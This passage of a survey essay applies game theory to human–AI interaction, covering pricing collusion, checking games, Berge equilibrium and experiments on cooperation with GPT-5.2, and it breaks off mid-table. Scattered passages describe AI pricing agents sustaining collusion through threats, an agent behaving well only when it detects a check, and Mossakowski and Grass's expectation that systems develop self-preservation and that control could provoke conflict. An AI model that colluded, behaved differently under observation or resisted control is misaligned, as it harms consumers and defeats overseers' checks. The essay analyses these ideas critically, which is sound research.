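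If both players use no-regret strategies, their average joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. In these equilibria, neither player can gain by choosing one fixed action in advance and ignoring the signals. Ordinary correlated equilibrium is stricter because players can decide whether to obey after hearing their signals. The two concepts coincide when each player has only two actions, but with more actions the coarse version allows more outcomes.

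A stricter test of learning leads to the stricter equilibrium. For each action a player chose, the test checks whether another action would have done better in the rounds where the player chose it, rather than comparing the player's whole record with a single action. Fudenberg and Levine report Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra's result that if all players pass this test, their average joint play converges to the set of correlated equilibria.

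These results concern averages, which can settle while the actions keep changing. Suppose the translator and the agent take turns insisting in the game of chicken, so that each averages 4.5 per round. If the other had made the same moves, always insisting would have averaged 3.5 and always giving way would have averaged 4, so neither has any regret. Their average play is a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though both change their action every round.

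Each player's average behavior can also match an equilibrium when their joint behavior does not. Fudenberg and Levine describe a game in which two players each choose A or B and earn 1 each if their choices differ and 0 if they match. Each player expects the other to choose according to past frequencies and picks the best response. If both start by thinking B slightly more likely, both choose A. Now A looks more likely, so both choose B, and so on. Each player chooses A half the time, as in the game's mixed Nash equilibrium, which would earn each of them 0.5 per round on average. But their choices always match, so they earn nothing. To tell whether a pair has reached an equilibrium, an observer has to look at how often each combination of actions occurs, not just at each player's own frequencies.

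Adding some randomness when the options look almost equally good solves this problem. No deterministic rule can be no-regret in every game. In a game where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, anyone who can predict a rule's next move can beat it every time. A person can predict a deterministic program's moves if they can run a copy of it.

A coarse correlated equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium of a larger game, in which each player commits, before hearing any signal, either to follow it or to play a fixed action. The players' learning strategies need not be in Nash equilibrium. For example, the no-regret learner facing tit-for-tat could have raised its payoff to 3 per round by cooperating.

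### When people take pricing back from their AI agents

Sellers delegate a decision in much the same way when they let AI agents set their prices. In *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) study what happens to high prices when some sellers go back to setting prices by hand. In their model, N sellers each name a price between 0 and 1 in every round. The seller with the lowest price makes the only sale and earns that price, sellers who tie split it, and sellers have no costs. In a single round, competition drives the price almost to zero.

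Over many rounds, the agents can keep the price at 1 by threatening to cut their own prices if anyone undercuts it. Collina and colleagues assume that the agents' strategies form an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, and that a person who replaces an agent uses a no-regret strategy. The remaining agents keep their existing strategies.

If the threat is to charge 0 forever, one person who experiments with a lower price will bring the whole market down to 0. Milder threats also deter undercutting and leave the price higher once someone has triggered them, but there is a limit to how high it can stay. The sellers share at most 1 per round, so the seller who earns least gets at most 1/N. In equilibrium, this seller can't do better by switching to another strategy, including pricing by hand. If a person takes over and earns at most c = 1/N per round without regret, no fixed price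 would have earned more than c. A fixed price p earns p whenever all the other sellers charge more, so the others' lowest price can exceed p in at most a share c/p of the rounds. Adding this up over all values of p limits the average market price to

c + c × ln(1/c) = (1 + ln N)/N

| Number of sellers | Highest average price after one person takes over |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.33 |
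| 100 | 0.06 |

An equilibrium constructed for a long game with finely spaced prices reaches this limit. The limit is somewhat higher for anyone in the lower-earning half of the market, but as the market grows, both limits shrink at the same rate.

In a market with only two sellers, one person and one AI agent, the sellers can sustain most of the high price. In the equilibrium that reaches 0.85, the agent responds to undercutting by drawing its price at random so that the person earns about 0.5 whatever price they choose, the same as when their own agent was colluding. Punishing the person this way lowers the agent's own income from 0.5 to about 0.35.

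The effect of a person taking over from a pricing agent depends on which seller's agent is replaced. Collina and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which one seller charges just under 1 and makes every sale, while the others stay at 1 because of threats against each other. If a person replaces the top seller's agent, the price stays close to 1 however many sellers there are. They suggest that regulators looking for collusion might learn more from how low-profit sellers set prices than from how the most profitable seller does.

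With several people in the market, the result no longer depends on who they are or on how the agents play. If M people use no-regret strategies, the average price is at most M/e^(M−1), or about 0.74 for two people, 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five.

The results for one person hold in what Collina and colleagues call an adoption equilibrium, in which each seller does at least as well by keeping its agent as by switching to a no-regret strategy. The agents don't need to be in a full Nash equilibrium, so a seller might do better still with some other strategy.

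The prisoner's dilemma shows how weak this condition is. Suppose two owners each run an agent that cooperates until the other side defects twice in a row, and then defects forever. Both agents average 3 per round. An owner who took over and defected every other round would average 4, so the agents aren't in Nash equilibrium. But an owner who took over and played a no-regret strategy would soon defect twice in a row and end up averaging about 1. Both owners therefore keep their agents, and the pair is in adoption equilibrium. The pair is a Nash equilibrium only in a smaller game where each owner can either keep the agent or play a no-regret strategy.

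High prices can also survive if the agents know that a person has replaced one of them. Collina and colleagues consider agents that settle on a new equilibrium among themselves once they know which seller is a person and what strategy that person uses. The agents no longer have to carry out the old threats that kept the person's earnings low, and the price can stay close to 1 in a market of any size. Whether human pricing breaks up collusion therefore depends partly on whether anyone retrains or re-prompts the agents afterwards.

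The assumption that people have no regret is also open to doubt. In Chasnov and colleagues' cursor game, people playing against a machine that copied them settled on an action that would not have been their best if the machine had kept its own action fixed. They had regret by the definition above, because they were responding to how the machine reacted. A seller who understands that a price cut will start a price war may likewise keep the price high. The no-regret assumption fits best when a seller faces many rivals and can't tell how they respond.

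### Beliefs that nothing puts to the test

Even a good learner can learn only from what it sees. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, Levine and Fudenberg (1993) define an equilibrium in which each player's strategy is a best response to beliefs that are correct about everything that happens during play. Those beliefs may be wrong about what would happen if someone played differently. Later versions of the concept cover players who don't see everything that happens.

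Suppose the translator now hands whole documents to the agent, for a client who never reports errors. The agent can be careful or careless, and the translator can check the work or send it off unchecked:

| | Agent is careful | Agent is careless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Translator doesn't check | 4, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Translator checks | 3, 2 | 2, 0 |

The only Nash equilibrium is mixed. The agent is careful two-thirds of the time and the translator checks one-third of the time, which gives the translator an average of 2.67 and the agent 2. But suppose the translator is sure that the agent is careful and never checks, and the agent has correctly learned this and is always careless. The agent earns 3. The translator expects 4 but gets 0, because the translations are bad and will eventually lose them the client's trust. Nothing the translator sees contradicts the mistaken belief, so this can go on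 indefinitely. It is a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because the translator's best response to a careless agent is to check.

According to Battigalli, self-confirming and Nash equilibria coincide if each player sees their own payoff and what they learn about the other side does not depend on their own action. Neither condition holds in the case of the translator who never checks. Both would hold if the client reported every error and the agent always found out whether the translator had checked, and this equilibrium would then no longer exist.

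A player who sees their own payoff can still keep a false belief. In another of Battigalli's examples, adapted here, the agent prepares a careful draft of every document, but the translator fears that the drafts are careless and never opens them. Working by hand earns the translator 2. Using a draft would earn 3 if it was careful and 0 if it was careless, so a translator who thinks the chance of a careful draft is below 2/3 keeps working by hand. The translator gets the expected payoff of 2 every time and never learns that the drafts are careful. The agent earns 1 for a careful draft and 0 for a careless one, whether or not anyone reads it, so in the only Nash equilibrium the agent is careful and the translator uses its work.

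According to Fudenberg and Levine, self-confirming equilibria in two-player games have the same outcomes as Nash equilibria, provided that each player sees every move that either side actually makes. The result doesn't apply to either example, because the translator doesn't see whether the agent was careful in the first and doesn't see the draft in the second.

Suppose instead that the agent writes a draft only when the translator asks for one, and the translator never asks. The translator's fear of careless drafts is then never tested. If the agent's strategy really were to write careless drafts on request, the agent would lose nothing, because no request ever comes, and the translator's refusal to ask would be a best response. The same outcome can therefore arise from a Nash equilibrium, but not from a subgame-perfect one, since the agent would do better to be careful if the translator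 did ask. The result for two players uses the same step, treating each side's untested belief as the other side's actual plan.

With three players, untested beliefs can sustain an outcome that no Nash equilibrium has. Suppose a translator and an editor could each take a dispute to an AI arbiter that can't tell which of them asked. Neither asks, because each believes the arbiter would favour the other. These beliefs can't both be true, but neither is tested because nobody asks. If each would gain more by winning than they would lose by losing, no rule the arbiter could follow, including a coin toss, would deter both of them, so they can't both stay away in a Nash equilibrium.

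If the arbiter could tell who had asked, it could rule against that person, and both beliefs could be true. Levine and Fudenberg's theorem for larger games similarly assumes that players can always identify who has departed from expected play. This condition always holds when there are two players and both see every move. *Self-confirming equilibrium (SCE)*, a set of lecture slides on the 1993 paper, adds the requirements that a single belief justify everything a player does and that players not think the others' choices are secretly linked. The 1993 paper also claimed that a broader condition, consistency, could replace the requirement that players can identify the deviator, but Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, found a counterexample and proved the result under a stricter version of consistency.

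The single-belief requirement often fails for AI systems, because millions of people may use the same model. Some ask for drafts and find them careful, while others never ask because they fear careless ones. Each group's beliefs fit its own experience, so the split can last. It isn't a Nash equilibrium, since everyone faces the same careful model and the second group would do better by using it. Fudenberg and Kamada (2015) point out in *Rationalizable partition-confirmed equilibrium* that the single-belief version describes people who pool their information. Published tests and user reviews could therefore end the split before any doubters try the model.

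Fudenberg and Kamada also study players who reason about what they can't see. In the checking game, a translator who knew the agent's payoffs would realise that when nobody checks, it gets 3 from being careless and only 2 from being careful, and would not trust it blindly. In Battigalli's example, a translator who knew the payoffs would realise that the agent always gains by being careful. In both cases, the mistaken belief lasts only because the translator doesn't know what the agent is trying to achieve, and users of commercial models often don't know this either.

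Another way out is to experiment. Suppose the translator thinks that the agent is either always careful or always careless, and that a single check would reveal which. Checking once costs 1 if the agent is careful, but if it is careless the translator can earn 2 per round from then on instead of 0. The check is worthwhile if the translator's confidence in the agent is below 2/(3 − δ):

| δ | Check once if confidence in the agent is below |
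| --- | --- |
| 0 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 91% |
| 0.99 | 99.5% |

This fits Fudenberg and Kamada's remark that very patient players experiment enough to rule out outcomes that aren't Nash. But one check is enough only if the agent's behaviour never changes. A new version of the model makes the old evidence unreliable, and an agent that can tell when it is being checked may be careful only during checks.

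Battigalli, Cerreia and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty*, find that players who are averse to uncertainty tend to stick with the status quo rather than experiment, because they know what their usual strategy yields but not what any other would. This aversion gives the translator who works by hand another reason never to open a draft. It would push the translator who never checks towards checking, if that translator felt any uncertainty about the agent, because checking guarantees at least 2 and sending work off unchecked guarantees nothing.

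The checking example can be a Nash equilibrium of a larger game only if one side can start that game with mistaken beliefs about the odds. Suppose chance decides before play whether the agent is careful or careless, and the translator is convinced that it is careful. Not checking is then a best response. A translator who knew the correct odds would check, and the equilibrium would no longer exist.

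### Stable agreement without a best response

Some recent work uses the word "equilibrium" for behaviour that has merely stopped changing. *An Entropy-based Framework for Hybrid Coalitions in Game Theory. Part I* (Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó, 2026) models a human and an AI system that each propose an action, only one of which goes ahead. Which one depends on how much the frequencies of their past proposals differ, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The AI system's proposal goes ahead if the difference is below a lower threshold, and the human's does if it is above an upper one. Between the thresholds, the human's proposal goes ahead with a probability equal to the difference. For example, if the human has proposed the first of two actions 90% of the time and the AI system 10% of the time, the difference is 0.53. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.85, the human's proposal would then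 go ahead with probability 0.53.

Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó say that the pair has reached a "frequency-convergence equilibrium" when the share of rounds spent in close agreement becomes stable. They state that this isn't a result about best responses or optimal strategies. In their simulations, which involved no real people, the two sides usually still disagreed after 200 steps but matched almost perfectly after 15,000 in most settings. Much of this follows from the learning rule, under which the AI system always shifts its frequencies towards the action that went ahead, while the simulated human does so only when the two are already close.

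A measure of agreement also can't identify the type of relationship. Two unconditional defectors agree perfectly, and so do two unconditional cooperators, but only the defectors are in Nash equilibrium. Stable agreement would guarantee a Nash equilibrium if each player cared only about matching the other, but that game would have different payoffs.

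## Equilibria between players who care about each other's payoff

Players who care about each other play a game with different payoffs. The French mathematician Claude Berge sketched an equilibrium for them in 1957. Two players are in a Berge equilibrium if neither could raise the other's payoff by changing strategy alone. *Mutual support in games* (Colman, Körner and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a husband who loves jazz and a wife who loves classical music. As an anniversary present, each buys the other a recording of the other's favourite kind of music.

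### Mutual help as an equilibrium

If the translator cooperates in a single prisoner's dilemma, the agent can give the translator 3 by cooperating or 0 by defecting. The same is true with the roles reversed, so mutual cooperation is a Berge equilibrium. It is the only one, because a defecting player could always raise the other's payoff by cooperating. Mutual cooperation isn't a Nash equilibrium, since either player could get 5 instead of 3 by defecting.

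Now suppose that each side values only the other's payoff. Exchanging the two numbers in each cell gives the game they are then playing:

| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Translator cooperates | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |
| Translator defects | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other side does, so mutual cooperation is the only Nash equilibrium. Colman and colleagues prove that in every two-player game, the Berge equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the game with payoffs exchanged. The proof is short because a player can raise the other's payoff in the original game exactly when the same change of strategy would raise their own payoff in the exchanged game.

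In the game of chicken over a key term, the only Berge equilibrium is for both sides to give way. Each side then gets 6, more than the 5.25 each could get with a mediator who uses secret cards.

The results are odder when players choose whole strategies for a repeated game. At δ = 0.8, two tit-for-tat players are in both a Nash and a Berge equilibrium. Two grim-trigger players are in a Nash equilibrium but not a Berge one, because the agent could help the translator by defecting once and then cooperating forever. The translator would respond by defecting permanently, and its expected total payoff would be 20 instead of 15, at the agent's expense.

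Mutual concern can also leave both sides worse off. Haller (2024), in *Berge equilibrium, altruism and social welfare*, points out that exchanging the players' payoffs twice restores the original game, so altruism makes both players worse off in a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs have already been exchanged once. In Haller's example, a couple own one concert ticket. If both are selfish, they both go out, have dinner together and get 4 each. If both are altruists, each stays at home so that the other can use the ticket. Nobody uses it, and they get 3 each.

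In Chasnov and colleagues' cursor game, mutual altruism would help only the human. If each player chose its number to minimize the other's cost, play would settle at h ≈ 0.49 and m ≈ 0.98. The human's cost would fall from 0.144 at the Nash equilibrium to 0.058, but the machine's would rise from 0.020 to 0.239.

### How much concern cooperation needs

Few players care only about the other player's payoff. Suppose each adds w times the other's payoff to their own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is then worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5, so cooperating is at least as good if w is 2/3 or more. *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* (2017) also finds that when both players care strongly about each other's payoff, the Berge outcome of the prisoner's dilemma is a Nash equilibrium.

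Two players who care moderately about each other's payoff can still end up with one exploiting the other. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w, where w is the weight a player gives to the other's payoff. A player with w = 1/2 prefers to cooperate with a defector but to defect against a cooperator. If both players have this weight, the game has two equilibria in which neither randomises, and in each of them one player defects while the other cooperates.

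People may also cooperate because they think it is right, whatever it does for the other side. Capraro and Perc (2021), in *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences*, call this the moral preference hypothesis: people prefer to follow their personal norms, meaning their own standards of right and wrong, beyond the economic consequences. They write player i's utility from an action a as

u_i(a) = v_i(π_i(a)) + μ_i·P_i(a)

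Here π_i(a) is the monetary payoff, v_i is the value the player puts on it, P_i(a) is how right the player thinks the action is, and μ_i is how much the player cares about doing right. To apply this to the translator, let v equal the monetary payoff and let P be 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + μ and defecting is worth 5, so μ must be at least 2 to sustain mutual cooperation in a single round.

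Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, study conditional cooperators, who get a bonus b only if both sides cooperate. These are the smallest values at which cooperating is at least as good as defecting:

| Added to the player's own payoff | Against a cooperator | Against a defector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| w times the other's payoff | w = 2/3 | w = 1/4 |
| μ for cooperating | μ = 2 | μ = 1 |
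| b for mutual cooperation | b = 2 | No value is enough |

A player with μ above 2 cooperates whatever it believes about the other player, but a conditional cooperator does so only if it thinks the other player will cooperate with a probability of at least 1/(b − 1), which is 1/2 when b = 3.

### Evidence that people and models have such preferences

In one experiment that Colman and colleagues describe, people chose their move after learning that the other player had already defected. Among those the experimenters had led to feel empathy for that player, 45% cooperated, compared with none in the control group. Concern for the other player can explain this result, but a bonus for mutual cooperation can't, because mutual cooperation was no longer possible.

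Capraro and Perc rely partly on experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of money and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. People accept an 8–2 split more often when the proposer's only alternative was 10–0 than when it was 5–5. Accepting or rejecting pays the same in both cases, so no utility function based only on money can explain the difference. In another experiment, asking people what they thought was morally right raised charitable donations by 44%.

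This evidence doesn't single out personal norms. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) finds that Capraro and Perc's function fits all seven experimental regularities it reviews, but so does a rival function that adds what other people approve of. *Human behaviour through a LENS* (2024) suggests that what others actually do probably matters more in games like the prisoner's dilemma, where a good choice may depend on what the other player will do. There is even less direct evidence for Berge equilibrium, since Haller knew of no experiments devoted to it.

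Developers can try to train this preference into language models. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o, using examples of the choices that a moral utility function recommends in a sequential prisoner's dilemma. But *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested language models in repeated dilemmas and found that they often failed to act morally when doing so lowered their payoff, even when the prompt set out the moral context, which means their μ was often too small to outweigh the gain from defecting.

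### The case for basing relations with AI on concern

Mossakowski and Grass want people to base their relations with advanced AI on Berge equilibrium and moral preferences rather than Nash equilibrium. Developers now treat an AI system as an agent whose objective they must constrain from outside. Mossakowski and Grass expect this approach to become unstable as systems grow more autonomous and develop subgoals such as self-preservation. They argue that selfish players often fail to reach Nash equilibria even when they exist, and they share Totschnig's worry that control could provoke conflict.

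Berge equilibrium requires players to know more, so the difficulty of reaching an equilibrium is a weak reason to prefer it. Games over scarce resources such as energy needn't be zero-sum, since both sides can lose from a fight over energy, though Mossakowski and Grass state that they are. If they were, mutual altruism wouldn't be a solution, because no change of outcome could make both sides better off.

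Mossakowski and Grass's next premise is that an AI system that gets nothing in return has no robust reason to keep cooperating. They raise this against the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal for AI systems that are uncertain about human goals, try to infer them and help people achieve them. The premise is true of a system with goals of its own, but an agent that valued only the translator's payoff would cooperate without any return, as the exchanged table shows. If training fails to produce concern for the other player's payoff, reciprocity matters because it gives the system a selfish reason to cooperate.

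They therefore look to mutual concern, and name three conditions for a Berge equilibrium, all of which they say current AI development fails:

| Condition | What it requires | Why current AI fails it, in their view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency | Each side knows the other's utility function well enough to maximise it | Even developers can't see what an AI system's utility function is |
| Mutual modelling | Each side believes that the other is also trying to help | AI systems have no reason to believe that people are maximising AI welfare |
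| Trust | Each side can detect defection, and defecting damages a reputation | AI systems have no mechanism for dealing with people who defect |

Lack of transparency is an obstacle to improving another player's payoff. People in the cursor experiments could find their own best responses without knowing the machine's cost, but they would have needed to see that cost to minimise it. A translator who wants to help an agent has the same difficulty, because it is hard to tell what the agent's payoffs are.

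Mutual modelling matters less than Mossakowski and Grass suggest, at least in the prisoner's dilemma. A player who cares only about the other player's payoff cooperates whatever it believes, because cooperating always gives the other player a higher payoff. Only conditional cooperators need to believe that the other player cares about them too.

The trust condition weakens the case against Nash, because selfish players can also sustain cooperation if they can detect and punish defection. Two grim-trigger players do so whenever δ is at least 1/2. AI systems also have some ways to deal with defectors. In a small repeated game, GPT-4 stopped cooperating for good after one defection. Outside such games, a system has few ways to withhold its work from its developer, though the rights to make contracts and to sue that Salib and Goldstein propose would provide some.

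Mossakowski and Grass consider moral preferences more robust than either kind of equilibrium, because people won't be able to enforce any equilibrium on a system that has surpassed them. The system would have to form its own norms, so they compare gradually extending its autonomy to parenting. Their example is Cade, a system of several agents built on Anthropic's Claude, one of which checks the main agent's intentions against ethical principles. Cade's log of conflicts between its stated positions and its trained compliance lists one case in which it kept to its stated position and six in which it complied instead, unnoticed. So far this is better evidence that a system can state norms than that it follows them.

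### Concern that fades or stays hidden

A Berge equilibrium doesn't deter a player who stops caring about the other's payoff from defecting. If the agent becomes selfish while the translator still cooperates unconditionally, the agent exploits the translator. Colman and colleagues write that a selfish player can't gain by defecting alone if the equilibrium gives each player at least what that player could guarantee by acting alone. The prisoner's dilemma is a counterexample. Either player can guarantee 1, and mutual cooperation gives each player 3, but a lone defector gets 5.

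Announcing that one cares about the other player's payoff doesn't solve the problem either. Haller notes that a selfish player does better by defecting whatever the other side believes, so the other side has no reason to trust a promise to play by Berge's rule.

In Ao and Wu's model, people choose AI agents to play one-shot prisoner's dilemmas for them against other people, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Some people are conditional cooperators with b = 3 and the rest are selfish, but nobody can tell which is which. Without AI agents, everyone defects if fewer than half are conditional cooperators.

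A "moral AI" that can only cooperate, and that the other side can recognise, changes this. Once conditional cooperators make up more than 1/6 of the population, some of them adopt it, and others cooperate when they see it. But selfish people can recognise it too. If 30% of people are conditional cooperators, about half of those adopt the moral AI. Adopters then average 0.9 points, less than mutual defection would give them, while selfish people average 1.64. If higher-earning types spread, the share of conditional cooperators shrinks towards 1/6 and use of the moral AI dies out.

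Letting people refuse to deal with anyone who doesn't use the moral AI can prevent this. There is then an equilibrium in which everyone uses it and earns 3, though other equilibria still favour selfish people. Hiding one's concern for others gives no protection in the long run. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018) proves that when players can almost never observe each other's preferences, an outcome in which nobody randomises can be stable only if it is a Nash equilibrium of the original game, which rules out mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma.

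Capraro and Perc's results concern single anonymous encounters, and Mossakowski and Grass acknowledge that extending them to repeated games is an open question. Norms may weaken with repetition. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), people contributed about as much to groups labelled AI as to groups labelled human, but contributions to both declined over ten rounds.

A simple extension suggests that a norm can both help and hinder cooperation. Suppose the norm gives each player an extra payoff of μ in every round in which they cooperate, and any defection leads to permanent mutual defection. Neither player then gains by defecting first if μ is at least 2 − 4δ, so at δ = 0.4, where selfish players can't sustain cooperation, a μ of 0.4 is enough. But once μ exceeds 1, each player would rather cooperate with a defector than defect in return, so the threat of permanent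 defection is no longer credible. A norm that allowed retaliation would avoid this problem.

### Rules for more than two altruists

In *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*, Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026) prove a result that is discouraging for the negotiated constitutions Mossakowski and Grass suggest, which would usually involve more than two parties. With three or more players, a Berge equilibrium requires that the others could not make any one player better off by changing their strategies together. Suppose that players might rank the options in any order, and that a rule must never select an option if everyone prefers another. Then the only rules that three or more Berge altruists can carry out are dictatorships, which always select one particular player's favourite, while self-interested groups of that size can also carry out other rules.

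One of these is the king-maker rule. Suppose a client names either the translator or the agent, who then chooses among three renderings of a term:

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Client | A | C | B |
| Translator | A | B | C |
| Agent | B | C | A |

The rule is meant to allow both A and B, the favourites of the two possible choosers, so any procedure for carrying it out needs one equilibrium that leads to A and another that leads to B. In a Berge equilibrium that leads to B, the others are already doing their best for the client, so as long as the client makes the same move, they cannot produce an option the client likes better than B. Since B is the client's last choice, the result must be B. By the same reasoning, the agent's move in an equilibrium that leads to A forces the result to be A. If the client and the agent both make these moves,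 the result would have to be both A and B, which is impossible, so no such procedure exists.

The theorem is about players who pursue only each other's interests, and it may not hold when preferences are more limited. Savva and colleagues give the example of matching people into pairs when remaining single is everyone's last choice. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a workable constitution for people and AI systems, but it shows that altruism alone won't provide one.

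### Nash equilibrium with different payoffs

Between two players, Berge equilibrium is Nash equilibrium with the payoffs exchanged, so the two concepts aren't rivals. Berge equilibrium adds a requirement of its own only with three or more players, because it covers what all the others could do together. The moral preference hypothesis is a claim about what players want rather than an equilibrium concept, so predicting how two such players will behave still requires something like Nash equilibrium.

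Mossakowski and Grass therefore propose changing what people and AI systems value, so that cooperation becomes a Nash equilibrium of the game they are actually playing. If the translator and the agent each have a μ above 2, they will cooperate even in a single round. If the agent's next version has a μ of 0, it will defect in a single round. In a repeated game, it will cooperate only if the translator can detect defection and is willing to punish it.

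## How people play when the partner is a machine

Because a victim of extortion earns most by cooperating in every round, extortion tests whether people will punish at a cost to themselves.

### Whether people give in to extortion

Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski ran the first such test in 2014. They paired people with computer programs for 60 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and did not tell them that the other player was a program. According to *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people cooperated with extortionate programs half as often as with generous ones, and the generous programs earned more. People gave in to extortion only partly, and their resistance reduced their own earnings.

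Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2015) used the same programs in *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma*, but their 64 participants knew that they were playing a computer and played it for 500 rounds. The extortionate program cooperated with probability 9/13 after mutual cooperation and 7/13 after exploiting the participant, and otherwise defected. As a result, it gained about three times as much as the participant did, relative to the payoff for mutual defection. The generous program lost about three times as much as the participant did, relative to the payoff for mutual cooperation.

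| | Against the extortionate program | Against the generous program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program's average payoff | 2.94 | 2.26 |
| Participant's average payoff | 1.70 | 2.75 |
| Participants' cooperation, all rounds | 68% | 65% |
| Participants' cooperation, first 100 rounds | 56% | 51% |
| Participants' cooperation, last 100 rounds | 76% | 72% |

The extortionate program earned more than the generous one, although people's overall cooperation rates against the two did not differ significantly. Participants fell short of their best possible average by about 0.2 points per round against the extortionate program and 0.25 against the generous one. Because the generous program takes on most of any loss, its average fell from a possible 3 to 2.26. The extortionate program lost a similar amount, but its possible average was higher, at 3.73.

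To find out which of the two changes mattered, *Extortion can outperform generosity* reports a larger experiment with 256 students in eight groups of 32. Its figures for long games with disclosure are identical to those of Xu and colleagues, so the two papers aren't independent evidence. The program that earned more in each condition was:

| | 60 rounds | 500 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants not told about the computer | Generous | Generous |
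| Participants told about the computer | No significant difference | Extortionate |

Neither change was enough alone. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* suggests that people demand less fairness from a machine and need time to learn how a partly random program responds. Learning is hard here because defecting always earns more in the current round and lowers earnings only later, when the program cooperates less often.

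People also have a strategic reason to treat a machine differently, since a human extorter might settle for less if the victim resists, but a fixed program never will. Participants who knew they were playing a computer cooperated 61% of the time right after the extortionate program defected, which is consistent with having given up trying to change it. But they knew only that the other player was a computer, so they may not have thought of it as fixed.

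Learning can't fully explain the effect of length either. People behaved differently in the first 60 rounds of the long games than in the short games, even though they had had the same amount of practice. They may have been more willing to invest in a relationship they expected to last.

### What a conversation changes

None of these programs could talk, but in a 2018 experiment that Anwar and Georgalos cite, Crandall and colleagues gave a learning algorithm stock phrases for proposing plans and reacting to broken ones. The phrases roughly doubled the rate of mutual cooperation between people and the algorithm, matching the rate between pairs of people who could use the same phrases. The experiment shows that an algorithm can cooperate as well as a person does. It doesn't show that people treat a known machine as they would treat a person, because the screen hid who the partner was.

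Anwar and Georgalos told their participants what they were playing against. Each person played seven games, or 30 rounds in all, in one of four groups. Players earned 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the other player earned nothing.

| Partner and chat | Participants | How often participants cooperated |
| --- | --- | --- |
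| GPT-5.2, no chat | 54 | 49% |
| GPT-5.2, one chat before each game | 72 | 84% |
| GPT-5.2, a chat before every round | 54 | 85% |
| Another person, a chat before every round | 54 | 76% |

With these payoffs and δ = 0.8, cooperation and mutual defection were both equilibria in every group. Someone choosing between grim trigger and constant defection can expect to do better with grim trigger if they think there is at least a 27% chance that their partner has chosen it too. A chat can raise that estimate. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in nearly every game, with or without a chat, so the change in play came from the participants.

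Without a chat before the game, many people played badly against GPT-5.2, which behaved much like a tit-for-tat player. Against such a player, constant defection earns an expected 105 points per game, while steady cooperation earns 150. Some people learned this from experience, and mutual cooperation rose from 34% of rounds in the first three games to 52% in the last three. Even in those last three games, a chat before each game raised people's cooperation by 29 percentage points.

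Uncertainty about the partner can't explain all the mistakes. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had people play a computer that they knew would follow grim trigger. Participants therefore had no reason to be kind to their partner and no doubt about its strategy. Only 1 to 3% of them always played as a payoff-maximising player would, and only 3 to 8% did so at least 95% of the time.

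In the GPT-5.2 experiment, chatting before every round added almost nothing to the effect of a single chat. Dvorak and Fehrler had earlier found that chatting before every round raised cooperation between people by about 11 points, in an experiment with the same payoffs but where players sometimes saw each other's moves incorrectly. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that people use later chats to repair a breakdown in cooperation, and that GPT-5.2 seldom caused one. Without a chat, cooperation broke down in 64% of games, and the human defected first in almost all of those breakdowns. With chats, it broke down in roughly 30% of games, and the human again usually defected first.

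GPT-5.2 also stated a rule for the rest of the game, most often tit-for-tat, in 98% of the chats before a game, compared with 21% for people. A participant who had read "if you defect, I'll defect next round" didn't have to defect to find out how the model would respond.

The breakdown by speaker doesn't support Anwar and Georgalos's conclusion that people keep their promises to cooperate but carry out only half of their threats. The figure for threats comes from 108 cases in the games with a chat before every round, and it combines threats by people and by GPT-5.2. People made threats in only about 14 of the 849 chats in those games, so at least 94 of the 108 cases must have involved threats by GPT-5.2. People also made very few of the conditional promises. The evidence is mostly about the model, which often didn't carry out its threats.

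If GPT-5.2 forgave half of all defections, it would barely deter them. Suppose it retaliates for one round after a defection with probability q and otherwise cooperates. A constant defector then earns 37 in the first round and an average of 37 − 20q in each later round, for an expected total of 185 − 80q. Cooperation earns 150, so q must be at least 44% for constant defection to earn no more than cooperation. At 50%, a selfish participant would still cooperate, but would lose only five points per game on average by always defecting. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, retaliating half the time would not be enough to deter defection.

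### How to estimate a strategy from a few rounds

Two people who cooperate equally often may be following different strategies. To tell these strategies apart, Anwar and Georgalos used the Strategy Frequency Estimation Method, which Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette introduced in 2011. The researcher lists candidate strategies and assumes that each person follows one of them but departs from it by mistake with some probability γ in any round. For each person, the method calculates how likely their moves would be under each strategy. It then finds the share of people using each strategy, and the value of γ, that make the whole group's moves most likely.

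Suppose γ is 10%, close to the estimates for the groups that could chat. A participant cooperates in all four rounds of a game, and the partner defects only in the second. Constant cooperation fits every move, tit-for-tat fits all but the third, and grim trigger fits only the first two. These are the probabilities of four cooperative moves under each strategy:

| Strategy | If the partner defects in round two | If the partner never defects |
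| --- | --- | --- |
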